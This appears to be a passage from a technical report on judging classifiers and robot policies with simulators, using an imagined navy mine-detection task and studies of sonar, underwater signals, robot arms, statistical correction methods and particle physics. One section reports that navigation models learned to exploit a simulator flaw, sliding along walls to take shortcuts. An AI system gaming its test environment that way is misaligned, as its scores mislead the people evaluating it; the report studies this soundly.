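Modelling the ground roughly correctly improved performance by more than eight percentage points, with the same vehicle models. A mine's echo also depends on the surrounding seabed, so a perfect scan of the casing would not be enough to simulate it. Choosing the ground at random worked as well as using the best single surface. This is useful for the navy because identifying the best surface would have required measured images to test on.

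The researchers also varied how finely Salsa samples the vehicle. With one ray per square centimetre of surface, accuracy was 85%, and sampling a hundred times more finely did not improve it. With one ray per 10 square centimetres, the images differed only slightly, but accuracy fell to 81.5%. With one ray per 100 square centimetres, the images were clearly worse, but accuracy fell by only another two points. The visible change in the images was therefore a poor guide to the loss of accuracy.

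### Useful training images need not look real

Blanford and Williams test whether simulated and measured images are indistinguishable. They caution at the end of their paper that indistinguishability may be sufficient for training on the simulated images, but is "potentially not a necessary condition".

Moore and colleagues trained networks on measured sonar data, starting some from random settings and others from settings learned on other kinds of image. For one common design, average precision was 54% from a random start, 66% after first training on radar images and 74% after first training on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. The photographs helped more than the radar images, even though they look less like sonar. The researchers think this may be because ImageNet is much larger and more varied.

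Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organization, found something similar in *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*. They trained a network to find 15 types of military vehicle in photographs, using 800 simulated images and 24 real ones of each type. On real photographs, it scored 0.76 for mean average precision, which also depends on whether the network locates the vehicle correctly. When they plotted the features the network extracted, the simulated and real images formed clearly separate groups. A discriminator using those features could easily have told them apart, although the network worked well on both.

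The radar teams deliberately made their images less realistic during training by randomly changing the resolution, the noise and the position of the vehicle. In the 2026 study, they also added small disturbances calculated to mislead the network. A classifier that has learned to ignore such changes is more likely to ignore the simulator's flaws too.

Test images need to be realistic in this respect, because the classifier has to miss the same share of them as it would of real images. A simulator can therefore be very good for training and still give misleading test scores.

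### Simulated and real scores for the same classifier

In a 2026 experiment, Camus and colleagues simulated a counterpart of each of the 3,203 measured test images, at the same angles, and repeated this with nine newly generated ground surfaces. They also disturbed the simulated test images to mimic the difference between simulation and reality. The classifiers trained on all nine kinds of ground averaged 93.6% accuracy on the simulated images and 87% on the measured ones, so the error rate on measured images was about twice the rate on simulated images.

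Testing and training with the same simulator also hid how much the choice of ground mattered. Classifiers trained on a single rough surface averaged 93.0% when the simulated test used the same kind of ground, almost matching those trained on all nine. On measured images, the single-surface classifiers scored between 82% and 86%. Using a different kind of ground in the simulated test lowered their average by 3.7 points, which revealed some of the weakness but still overestimated their scores on measured images.

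Heslinga and colleagues obtained a much closer match with sonar. Their SAS works below 30 kHz, low enough to detect objects buried in harbour mud. The targets were two aluminium cylinders, one solid and one filled with water, that stood in for unexploded munitions. Unlike Park and colleagues' method, their simulation included sound entering the metal and making it ring. They simulated more than a thousand views of the cylinders at different angles, burial depths and types of sediment, and inserted them into measured data.

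The researchers trained a network to tell these simulated cylinders from measured clutter, then tested it on simulated cylinders and on 87 measured views of the real ones. With the data in image form, the network did only slightly worse on the real cylinders than on the simulated ones. They repeated the experiment with the data arranged as a chart of echo strength by frequency and angle, which shows the ringing more directly, and the network did much worse on the real cylinders.

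The simulator and the cylinders were the same for both classifiers, but the simulated score was nearly right for one and far too high for the other because they used different information. Heslinga and colleagues note that the images had a higher signal-to-noise ratio, which may have made them more robust. Validating a sonar simulator with one classifier is therefore weak evidence about its accuracy for another that relies on different features of the echo. The good result for images is also limited because the 87 views show only two objects, both of simple shape, and TNO knew their dimensions and materials, while the navy would know much less about an enemy mine.

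TNO's other sonar experiment used only simulated data. Classifiers had to distinguish air-filled steel spheres from granite ones at distances of 2 to 15 kilometres, in four oceans with different sound-speed profiles. They did worst when their training data included nothing from the test ocean, and adding simulated examples from that ocean improved them. This suggests that the navy should set up its simulator for the bay where it will use the classifier. The experiment can't show how accurate the resulting score would be, because the test data were simulated too.

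*BLENDgänger*, by Smith, Jaber and colleagues at two German institutions, compared one simulated score with results from two real vehicles. The team worked with multibeam echosounders, which measure depth with a fan of narrow beams and produce a cloud of points instead of an image. They scanned a real 500-pound bomb, placed digital copies of it in a thousand simulated seabed scenes, and trained a network to label each point as noise, seabed, debris or munition. They then collected real data with two underwater vehicles, DeepLeng and Cuttlefish, at a test site with a pebble floor. The scores in the table measure the overlap between the network's labels and the correct ones, with 1 being perfect.

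| Type of point | Simulated test | DeepLeng | Cuttlefish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Seabed | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Debris | 0.88 | 0.06 | Not labelled |
| Munition | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.15 |

The simulated test underestimated detection of the munition with one vehicle and greatly overestimated it with the other. For DeepLeng, the order of the scores was also wrong, with munitions lowest in simulation but debris and noise lowest in reality.

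A second network, which drew a box around the bomb, had a mean average precision of 0.79 in simulation. On real data, it scored 1.0 on DeepLeng's three recordings and averaged 0.375 on Cuttlefish's three. Neither vehicle's score was close to the simulated one, although the average of all six recordings, 0.69, was reasonably close.

Smith and colleagues attribute Cuttlefish's poor results mainly to its path. In two of its three recordings it circled the target, so successive sweeps overlapped and the noise built up. The simulated vehicles had only made fairly straight passes. Cuttlefish also carried a different echosounder, which worked at 1.35 MHz instead of 400 kHz, so the path may not be the whole explanation. The navy can simulate circling if it knows the vehicle will do it, but it would have been hard to guess beforehand that circling would matter this much.

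The researchers found all of these discrepancies because they had kept some measured data for testing. Camus and colleagues concluded in 2025 that real measurements seem more useful for adjusting a simulator and validating a classifier than for training. But a few real images can also be very valuable in training. When Heslinga and colleagues added just two real photographs of each vehicle to their simulated training set, one network's score rose from 0.34 to 0.56. If the navy obtains images of twenty dummy mines in the bay, it will have to decide how many to train on, since it can't use those same images to check the simulated detection rate.

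## Whether simulated scores rank systems as real tests do

To choose among several classifiers for the bay, the navy only needs the best one to score highest in simulation. To find out how often this happens, researchers score several systems in simulation and in reality and compare the rankings. Most of the evidence comes from robotics, where a real trial takes minutes and a failure has minor consequences, but one recent study made the comparison underwater.

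### Three measures of agreement

*Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* (Qian, An and colleagues, 2026) introduces UAMR-ShiftBench, a benchmark for software that sorts underwater signals into seven types, including steady tones, frequency sweeps and several ways of encoding data. The researchers trained six classifiers on simulated signals only. They then tested the classifiers on simulated signals with more noise, unfamiliar waters or unfamiliar transmission settings, and on recordings from two trials in the South China Sea in 2025. The table gives the percentage of signals each classifier identified correctly, compared with about 14% for guessing.

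| Classifier | Simulated tests | March trial | November trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCP-TriCA (the team's own) | 74.6 | 91.1 | 94.9 |
| IQFormer | 69.5 | 71.0 | 63.8 |
| S&SEFM | 65.2 | 75.4 | 65.5 |
| TSTR | 62.0 | 60.7 | 71.9 |
| TRN | 39.3 | 29.4 | 43.1 |
| R&CNN | 14.9 | 13.0 | 14.3 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the real scores follow a straight line when plotted against the simulated ones. If x is a system's simulated score, y its real score, and x̄ and ȳ the averages over all systems, then

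r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ (x − x̄)² · Σ (y − ȳ)²]

The correlation coefficient r is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 when there is no linear relationship, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. The steepness of the line doesn't matter, so r would still be 1 if every real score were half the simulated one. Between the simulated and real scores, r is 0.97 for March and 0.95 for November.

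Spearman's rank correlation uses only each system's position in the list. With n systems, no ties, and d as the difference between a system's two positions,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

In March, IQFormer and S&SEFM swapped places and the other four systems kept their ranks. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. In November, TSTR rose from fourth to second and IQFormer fell from second to fourth, so the squared differences sum to 8 and ρ is 0.77.

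Neither correlation shows how much real performance would be lost through a mistake in the ranking. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation. A system's violation is the largest difference in real score between it and any system that simulation ranks on the wrong side of it. The measure is the average violation over all systems, so 0 is best. In March, IQFormer and S&SEFM each have a violation of 4.43 percentage points and the other four systems have none, for an average of 1.5 points. In November, the violations are 8.07 points for both IQFormer and TSTR and 6.36 for S&SEFM, and the other three systems have none, for an average of 3.75 points.

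### How weak systems raise the agreement

All three measures look good, and SCP-TriCA came first in simulation and in both sea trials. But among the best four classifiers, the rank correlation is 0.8 in March and only 0.2 in November. In November, the three classifiers behind SCP-TriCA finished in the reverse of their simulated order. If SCP-TriCA had not been available, a navy relying on the simulated scores would have chosen IQFormer, which was less accurate than the best remaining classifier by 4.4 points in March and 8.1 in November.

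The two weakest classifiers account for much of the difference between these figures and the ones for all six. R&CNN did no better than guessing, which Qian and colleagues attribute mainly to a mismatch between its design and their test. Almost any simulation would have ranked it last. Adding such a system leaves the sum of squared rank differences unchanged but increases the number of systems, so the correlation rises. With the same three classifiers in reverse order, ρ is 0.2 for four systems and 0.77 for six. Adding another four useless classifiers to the six would raise it to 0.95. The mean maximum rank violation also falls as such systems are added, from 5.6 points for the best four to 3.75 for all six, and it would be 2.25 for ten.

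A navy choosing between good classifiers should therefore compute these measures for good classifiers only. That leaves few systems to compare. With four, a random ordering has a one-in-six chance of giving a rank correlation of at least 0.8, so the March figure is weak evidence by itself.

### Do two sea trials agree with each other?

Some of the disagreement could come from sampling error in the sea trials. The March trial has 700 recordings and the November trial has 1,400. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the 4.4-point difference between IQFormer and S&SEFM in March has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so that swap could be due to chance. The 8.1-point difference between TSTR and IQFormer in November is more than four times its standard error.

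Estimating the uncertainty from the number of recordings understates it, because all the recordings from one trial come from the same waters and season. However many recordings the team collected in a trial, the ranking might be different in other waters or seasons. S&SEFM beat TSTR by 15 points in the March trial but lost to it by 6 in the November trial. The rank correlation between the two trials is 0.83 for all six classifiers and 0.4 for the best four.

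Simulation predicted the rankings in the two trials about as well as one trial predicted the other. Its rank correlation with the trials averages 0.86 for all six classifiers and 0.5 for the best four. The simulated scores had the advantage of averaging over several kinds of condition and about 91,000 test signals. Even so, a navy that used test results from one bay to choose a classifier for another might not have chosen any better than it would have with simulation.

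### Noise levels and moving water

The simulated scores were a poor guide to the classifiers' accuracy at sea. SCP-TriCA was right 75% of the time in simulation, but 91% and 95% at sea. One likely reason is that the simulated tests were noisier. Tests in which the signal was weaker than the noise made up two-thirds of the simulated average by weight. Qian and colleagues don't give the noise level of the sea recordings, so the simulated and sea tests can't be matched exactly.

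When the simulated signals are at least as strong as the noise, SCP-TriCA scores 94% in unfamiliar waters, close to its results at sea. IQFormer scores 91%, 20 points above its March result and 27 points above its November result. No single correction for noise would therefore make both systems' simulated scores match their results at sea.

The amount of noise also affects how the systems rank. SCP-TriCA combines three descriptions of each signal: a spectrogram, a map of its repeating patterns and a set of higher-order spectra, which bring out regularities that an ordinary spectrum misses. The team also trained versions that used only one description. The table compares their scores in the harsh simulated tests, in a milder simulated test under the training conditions, and at sea.

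| Input | Harsh simulated tests | Mild simulated test | March trial | November trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating patterns | 67.7 | 83.0 | 65.9 | 64.6 |
| Spectrogram | 56.5 | 87.0 | 76.3 | 77.2 |
| Higher-order spectra | 54.0 | 84.2 | 80.9 | 67.1 |

The harsh tests rank the three versions in the reverse of their March order. The mild test, which involves no change of conditions, ranks them in exactly their November order. The version that uses repeating patterns leads in the harsh tests because it performs best in heavy noise, but that advantage helps little if the sea is quieter. A harder simulated test is therefore not necessarily a better one. The navy should report scores separately for each noise level, as it would for rippled and smooth seabed.

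Another experiment suggests that IQFormer did so badly at sea because it handles changing conditions poorly. The simulated signals came from a stationary source and receiver, with no Doppler shifts. Qian and colleagues also passed test signals through two measured underwater channels, which are recordings of how real water altered a known sound. On a fairly stable channel from the Oslofjord, IQFormer scored 92% and SCP-TriCA 94%. On a channel from the Norwegian continental shelf that changed much more over time, IQFormer scored 70% and SCP-TriCA 90%.

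On the shelf channel, the four best classifiers all scored within seven points of their November results. IQFormer probably relies on details of the signal that changing water destroys, and a test with a stationary source and receiver doesn't reveal this. The shelf channel still misordered the three classifiers that ranked below SCP-TriCA, and nobody could have known beforehand that it would resemble the South China Sea more than the fjord did. But a navy could run this kind of test with recordings it already has.

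Simulation was least useful for choosing between similar versions of one system. SCP-TriCA has a component called a gate, which sets how much the system relies on the higher-order spectra for each signal. Removing the gate lowered average accuracy in simulation by only 1.1 points, from 74.6% to 73.5%. In the real tests, removing it made almost no difference in March but lowered accuracy from 95% to 78% in November. Another version, which combined the three descriptions only at the end, scored 73.0% in simulation, slightly below the version without the gate, but 94% in November.

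### Robots that exploited a flaw in their simulator

Systems trained in a simulator can learn to take advantage of its errors. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested nine models that steer a small wheeled robot to a goal using its camera. They set up cardboard obstacles in a room and scanned it in 3D. Each model then made the same 45 trips in the real room and in the scanned copy. The real trips took about 40 hours in total.

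With settings close to those of a 2019 competition, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. Kadian and colleagues traced part of the problem to collisions. The real robot stops when it touches something, but the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, and the models had learned to use this to take shortcuts.

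They then turned sliding off and tried different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting raised the correlation for success rates to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36.

These improved figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings by comparing 22 combinations on the same nine models. If the 22 sets of simulated scores had been unrelated to the real scores and to one another, the best set would still typically have had a correlation of about 0.64 with the real scores. The combinations were closely related, which leaves less room for luck, and there was a good physical reason to turn sliding off. The choice of movement error is more doubtful, because the best setting had none, while real robots never move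 exactly as commanded. The researchers suggest that their model of the error may have been wrong.

The navy could avoid this problem by tuning its simulator on some classifiers and measuring agreement on others. It should also look for differences between simulated and real behaviour that have a physical explanation, as sliding did, because correcting those is more likely to help with classifiers it hasn't tested yet.

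### Robot arms and newer policies

Li and colleagues tested policies, which are programs that turn camera images and instructions into robot arm movements. The policies had learned from real robots, so they had no chance to learn to exploit the simulator. Their simulator, SIMPLER, pastes photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects and matches the colours of the arm and objects to real images. The researchers set the arm's controls by replaying recorded movements, without using the policies' scores.

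For six policies on three kinds of task, the average Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.924, and the mean maximum rank violation was 5.6 percentage points. Measuring how well policies predict the movements in held-out recordings, a common method that needs fewer resources, had a correlation of only 0.308. But three of the six policies were the same network at different stages of training, including one from the beginning. A policy that has barely started training is easy to rank correctly, as is a classifier that does no better than guessing, like the one discussed earlier.

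Simulated results are more convincing when they predict a real result that is then tested. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm, succeeding 0% of the time with one colouring and 29% with another, while a policy called RT-1-X was less affected. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in several kinds of gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's.

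Making a simulator look more realistic doesn't always make it rank systems more accurately. In a comparison of three policies, the rank violation was 8.7 points with no visual corrections. It rose to 14.2 when the team corrected the background and the drawer but not the arm, and fell to 5.0 when they corrected all three. The researchers suspect that the mismatch between parts of the scene confused the policies.

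*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares SIMPLER with two newer simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM, using five newer policies. The researchers ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials on nine tabletop tasks, changing the scene's appearance, the layout, the instruction's wording or the object. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested a simulator that builds scenes automatically from a video and compared it with a rival, PolaRiS, on seven tasks, with 25 real trials for each policy on each task. The table gives averages over tasks or kinds of change.

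| Simulator | Policies | Tasks | Pearson correlation | Rank violation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, original test | 6 | 3 | 0.92 | 5.6 |
| SIMPLER, newer policies | 5 | 7 | 0.40 | 12.8 |
| VLA-Arena | 5 | 9 | 0.73 | 6.0 |
| REALM | 5 | 9 | 0.79 | 3.0 |
| SimFoundry | 3 to 5 | 7 | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| PolaRiS | 3 to 5 | 7 | 0.31 | 22.9 |

SIMPLER's correlation with real scores fell from 0.92 to 0.40 when other researchers used it with newer policies. The tasks and the real robot also changed, so the policies may not be the only reason for the drop. Each policy had only five real trials per task for each kind of change, or 45 over nine tasks, so the standard error of a difference between two policies could be as large as 10 points. Many of the apparent ranking mistakes could therefore be due to errors in the real scores.

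The average rank correlations were 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. VLA-Arena and REALM both ranked the policy π0.5 first for all four kinds of change, and π0.5 performed best in real tests for three of them. Each simulator therefore identified the best policy three times, but this is less impressive because it picked the same policy every time.

The researchers also checked whether the simulators correctly ranked the kinds of change by how much they reduced performance. The navy's equivalent question is which seabed its classifier will perform worst on. In real tests, unfamiliar objects reduced performance most, followed by changes of layout, while changes of appearance had little effect. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena changes of layout had a much larger effect than unfamiliar objects.

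Briefly training the policies on examples from REALM before testing them there raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten examples per task worked best. With twenty, the simulated effects of the different changes matched the real ones less well than with no extra training. The researchers found the best number by comparing the results with the real scores, so the objection to the tuned navigation simulator also applies to this improvement.

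SimFoundry has the best figures of the newer simulators, but they include three tasks with only three policies each. Two unrelated sets of three scores have a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven. SimFoundry's simulated success rates can also be far from the real ones even when the correlation is high. On a task of putting a marker away in a drawer, the three policies succeeded 60%, 48% and 32% of the time in reality, but 20%, 4% and 0% of the time in simulation. The correlation was still 0.915, and the simulator ranked the policies in the correct order.

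PolaRiS ranked the policies poorly partly because its scenes were too hard for them. Of its 29 simulated success rates, 20 were below 10%, which left little difference to rank the policies by. The navigation simulator had the opposite problem, with nearly every model scoring close to 100%. Ranawaka and colleagues, whose own simulator competes with PolaRiS, ran the comparison themselves and left out the short period of training on simulated data that PolaRiS's developers consider important.

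Two other recent studies report strong correlations. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) replaced the physics program with a network trained on about 600 recordings of each task to predict video. It compared four types of policy on four real tasks, from 20 matched starting positions each. Simulated scores tended to be slightly too high on three of the tasks. The comparison included policies from partway through training, which widens the range of scores. All the starting positions came from the network's training data, so the comparison doesn't test how well the network would rank policies in unfamiliar situations. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared four policies, with 100 simulated and 20 real trials for each configuration.

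### Systems of a new kind

The policies in SimFoundry's main comparison were trained on real demonstrations. Ranawaka and colleagues also trained policies on demonstrations from SimFoundry itself, and tested both kinds of policy in simulation and in reality. The table gives the success rates of π0.5 after each type of training.

| Training demonstrations | Marker task, simulated | Marker task, real | Rubbish task, simulated | Rubbish task, real |
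|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 20% | 60% | 4% | 48% |
| Simulated | 60% | 20% | 48% | 20% |
| Both | 60% | 92% | 60% | 96% |

On both tasks, the policy trained in simulation did much better than the policy trained on real demonstrations in simulated tests, and much worse in real ones. In the marker task, the two success rates are exactly reversed. The team also tested another policy, π0, with the same three kinds of training. Across all six versions, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores for the marker task is about 0.31, compared with 0.915 for the three policies trained on real demonstrations.

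The gap was even larger on a two-armed robot, where simulated scores did not distinguish a policy that never worked in reality from one that worked almost half the time. Four policies trained in simulation to throw away rubbish succeeded in 97% or 98% of simulated trials with the original objects, but their real success rates were 0%, 9%, 45% and 28%.

The reversal happened with the same simulator, task and robot arm, so a simulator that has ranked one kind of system well may still get the ranking wrong when another kind is added. The type of input a system uses can also matter. TNO's simulated cylinders gave a nearly correct score for a network that used sonar images but a misleading one for a network that used charts of frequency and angle.

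The navy could easily run into this problem if one of its classifiers learned from old images of real mines at the sandy site and another learned from simulated mines on the bay's kind of seabed. The second might be better in the bay, but it would also have an unfair advantage in a test that used the same simulator. A different simulator would remove some of that advantage, but a test with real mines or dummies would show more directly which classifier is better. If their detection rates in the bay differed as much as the real success rates in the marker task, one classifier would find about twelve of twenty dummies and the other about four.

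## Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

If the navy lays dummies in the bay, it can use them to correct its simulated detection rate. This method, called prediction-powered inference, requires paired trials, in which the same test case runs once in reality and once in simulation.

Suppose the navy simulates 2,000 mines at random places in the bay, and the classifier finds 80% of them. The navy then lays 60 dummies, also at random places, and simulates each dummy in its own position. The classifier finds 37 of the real dummies (0.62) and 46 of their simulated counterparts (0.77). The method takes the average of the 2,000 simulated results and adds the mean real-minus-simulated difference from the pairs:

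0.80 + (0.62 − 0.77) = 0.65

The estimate is higher than the real average of 0.62 because the dummies happened to land in slightly difficult places. The simulator gave 0.77 for those places and 0.80 for the whole bay, so the method adds the difference of 0.03 to the real average, giving 0.65.

A poor simulator makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the places are chosen at random, the simulated scores in the pairs and in the larger set have the same expected average, so they cancel on average even if they are very wrong. For example, if the classifier found every simulated mine, both simulated averages would be 1.00 and the estimate would be 0.62, the average from the real trials.

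### How much precision the simulations add

Let σ² be the variance of the real results across cases, and suppose the simulated results have the same variance. Let r be the correlation between real and simulated results across the pairs. This r is measured across individual mines for one classifier, unlike the correlations across systems that measure agreement on rankings. A simulator can rank six classifiers perfectly and still fail to predict which mines any of them will miss.

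If real and simulated results each have variance σ² and their correlation is r, the difference between them has variance 2(1 − r)σ². With unlimited simulations, the simulated average adds no error, so the estimate's variance is 2(1 − r) times what the real trials would give alone. The simulations therefore reduce the variance only if r is above 0.5. Below that, subtracting the simulated results adds more noise than it removes.

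An older technique, control variates, avoids this by multiplying every simulated result by a weight β. The variance of the difference is then σ²(1 + β² − 2βr). Its minimum, at β = r, is (1 − r²)σ², which is never larger than σ², the variance with the real trials alone.

| Correlation r | Variance with full weight, 2(1 − r) | Variance with the best weight, 1 − r² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
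| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

In the navy's example, suppose that the classifier found 36 of the dummies in both reality and simulation. The two results then disagree for 11 of the 60 pairs, and r is about 0.62. The real trials alone have a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference reduces it to 5.3, and using the best weight, about 0.7, reduces it to 5.0 and moves the estimate to 0.64. Without a simulator, the navy would need about 86 real dummies to reach a standard error of 5.3 points and about 96 to reach 5.0.

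Measuring a 90% detection rate to within five points takes 140 dummies. With unlimited simulations and the best weight, that number would fall to 60 if the correlation r were 0.76, and to 20 if it were 0.93. A simulator can be far too optimistic and still reach such a correlation, because an error that is the same for every mine cancels out and only errors that vary from mine to mine reduce the precision.

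### Sixty paired trials with a robot arm

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to robot arms, using a method they called SureSim. They tested two policies on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the other, π0, had extra training on seven objects. For the simulated trial paired with each real one, they made a 3D model of the object from a single photograph. For the extra simulations, they used more than 2,000 objects from an existing digital collection.

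A single simulated grasp is hard to pair with a real one, because a tiny shift in the object's position can turn success into failure. The researchers therefore averaged 20 simulated attempts for each real one, with the object placed at different points within a 2-centimetre square around its real position. Each estimate used 60 pairs, and the table gives averages over 100 random draws. The last column compares SureSim with real trials alone, based on how many real trials would give an equally narrow 90% confidence interval.

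| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

Based on the variances, the expected savings were about 48% and 35% in the first two cases. SureSim saved less, probably because its intervals are valid at any sample size and must allow for a wider range of possible values when simulated results are included. Running more simulations would not have eliminated the shortfall. In the second case, the intervals stopped narrowing after about 500 extra simulations because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

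The third case leaves out a difficult starting position. The policy's real score then averaged 0.98, so the simulator had hardly any variation to predict, and the differences varied twice as much as the real scores. The navy could have the same trouble with a classifier that finds 98% of real mines, because the simulator can help only by predicting which few the classifier will miss.

The extra simulations must also cover the same mix of cases as the real trials, and SureSim's test had a weakness here. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.825 on the real objects and 0.820 on their simulated copies, so the simulator had almost no average error. But π0 averaged 0.772 on the objects from the digital collection, which lowers the combined estimate to about 0.78. The drop of about 0.05 could be due to chance in which objects were chosen, or to a bias from switching collections. The navy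 can avoid this doubt by sampling the locations of its dummies and its simulated mines from the same map of the bay.

### Control variates in driving

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used control variates with a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. They had 138 real passages through intersections, each with a simulated counterpart, and 781 more simulated ones. For the average closest distance to another vehicle, the real and simulated values had a correlation of 0.995, and adding the simulations cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Matching that variance with real drives alone would have taken 807 passages.

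The correlation was probably so high because the simulator started from a recording of the same scene. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) takes a similar approach for robot arms, using 3D reconstructions of real scenes. The navy could try this by making semisynthetic images from real images of the seabed close to each dummy. It could also make them from hundreds of other seabed images in the same survey, which need no dummies.

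The method helped much less with a four-legged robot. Across 200 pairs, the real and simulated errors in following a commanded speed had a correlation of only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used 50 of the pairs, and the variance was only about 6% below that of the real trials alone. Luo and colleagues equate a result like this with 38% more real tests, but that figure seems to leave out the pairs spent on training. With those pairs included, the gain is equivalent to about 6% more tests.

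Badithela and colleagues found a more serious problem with control variates, which can produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. They tested this in a case where the true average was known, using one simulator setting as reality and another, with different lighting, as the simulation. As they added simulated trials, the share of control-variate intervals that contained the true average tended to fall. The method estimates the variance from the same small set of pairs and then treats that estimate as exact. If the 60 pairs happen to agree unusually well, the interval will be too narrow, and the navy has no way to tell. SureSim's intervals are wider partly because they don't depend on such an estimate.

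### Newer methods that need no pairs

Pairs are often hard to get because the navy has to know where a dummy lies, how deep it has sunk and which way it points before simulating it in the same position. Two methods from 2026 do not require this information.

In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) train a network on whatever related data they have to predict the real score from a description of the scene. The network then replaces the simulator in the formula. In one experiment, they had trained and evaluated a driving policy in the United States and wanted to estimate its average error in Germany, measured as the distance between its planned position and the actual one three seconds later. They combined the American results with a limited number of German tests and about 87,000 German scenes that had no test results. The estimate's variance was 15% to 20% lower than with the German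 tests alone, equivalent to running roughly 18% to 25% more tests.

The navy's move from the sandy site to the bay is a similar problem, and the navy too would have many images of the bay without labelled mines. The gain was larger, 38.4%, when the researchers used results from five earlier versions of a policy to evaluate a sixth, but that experiment used a detailed simulation in place of the real road.

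*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators differently. The method tests a candidate value for the real detection rate, say 90%, with an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against that value. The gambler picks a stake before each real trial, and the bets are fair if the candidate is correct. One such bet multiplies the money by 0.8 if the classifier finds the dummy and by 2.8 if it misses. At a true rate of 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1, so the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. If it reaches 20, the navy can reject 90% as the real detection rate. The candidates that are not rejected form a 95% confidence interval.

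The simulators only help choose the stakes. If the simulated rate is near 60%, betting on misses is sensible, and if the true rate is 62%, the gambler would typically pass 20 units after about twelve dummies. If the simulators are wrong, the gambler bets poorly and the interval stays wide, but it is still valid. The navy can check the interval after every dummy and stop when it is narrow enough, although stopping this way would invalidate most ordinary intervals.

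Across synthetic data and robot tests, the intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those from nine other methods, which did not include SureSim. The reduction was 10% with at most 10 real trials and 32% with at most 30. In two of the robot tests, the "simulators" were a varied set of invented score distributions with no physics. Much of the gain can evidently come from a reasonable range of guesses, so a narrow interval from this method is not evidence that a simulator is accurate.

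### How particle physicists correct their simulations

Particle physicists have used real data to correct classifier results from simulations for years. ATLAS and CMS are two large detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where colliding protons produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. The teams that run the detectors train classifiers to pick out b-jets, which contain a particle with a b quark, using simulated collisions in which they know what each jet is. According to *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), virtually every ATLAS or CMS result that relies on classifying jets uses simulations corrected with ratios measured in real data.

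To measure a ratio, physicists need real jets whose type they can infer without the classifier. In *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2026) used jets from top-quark decays. A top quark nearly always decays into a b quark and a W boson, and the W boson can produce an electron or a muon. An event with one electron, one muon of opposite charge and exactly two jets therefore probably began with two top quarks, so both jets are likely to be b-jets.

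Such a set of events is called a control sample. Only about 58% of events had two b-jets, even in the part of this sample richest in them. The physicists therefore estimated the mix of jets and the classifier's efficiency (its detection rate) together, using three other groups of events that contained more jets of other types. They did this separately for four ranges of jet momentum and six ranges of classifier score.

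The correction is the efficiency in real data divided by the efficiency in simulation. If 60% of simulated b-jets and 54% of real ones fall in a given score range, the ratio is 0.9, and each simulated b-jet in that range counts as 0.9 of a jet. For GN2, the current ATLAS classifier, the ratios ran from 0.9 to 1.3. The uncertainty was about 1% for high-scoring jets with momentum above 60 GeV, and up to 25% for the lowest-scoring jets between 20 and 40 GeV.

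More collisions would do little to improve the best of these figures. For high-scoring jets between 60 and 140 GeV, the total uncertainty was 0.9%, with 0.4% from the limited number of events and 0.8% from other sources (the two add as squares). The largest of the other sources was the simulation of top quarks, which the physicists need to work out what the control sample contains. They estimated its effect by repeating the analysis with different simulation programs.

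ATLAS has also measured the ratios in a second control sample, which contains events with only one electron or muon. *Simultaneous efficiency measurements of b- and c-jets in tt̄ events* (2026) plots the two sets of results together. This comparison is a useful check because physicists apply the ratios to many other kinds of collisions.

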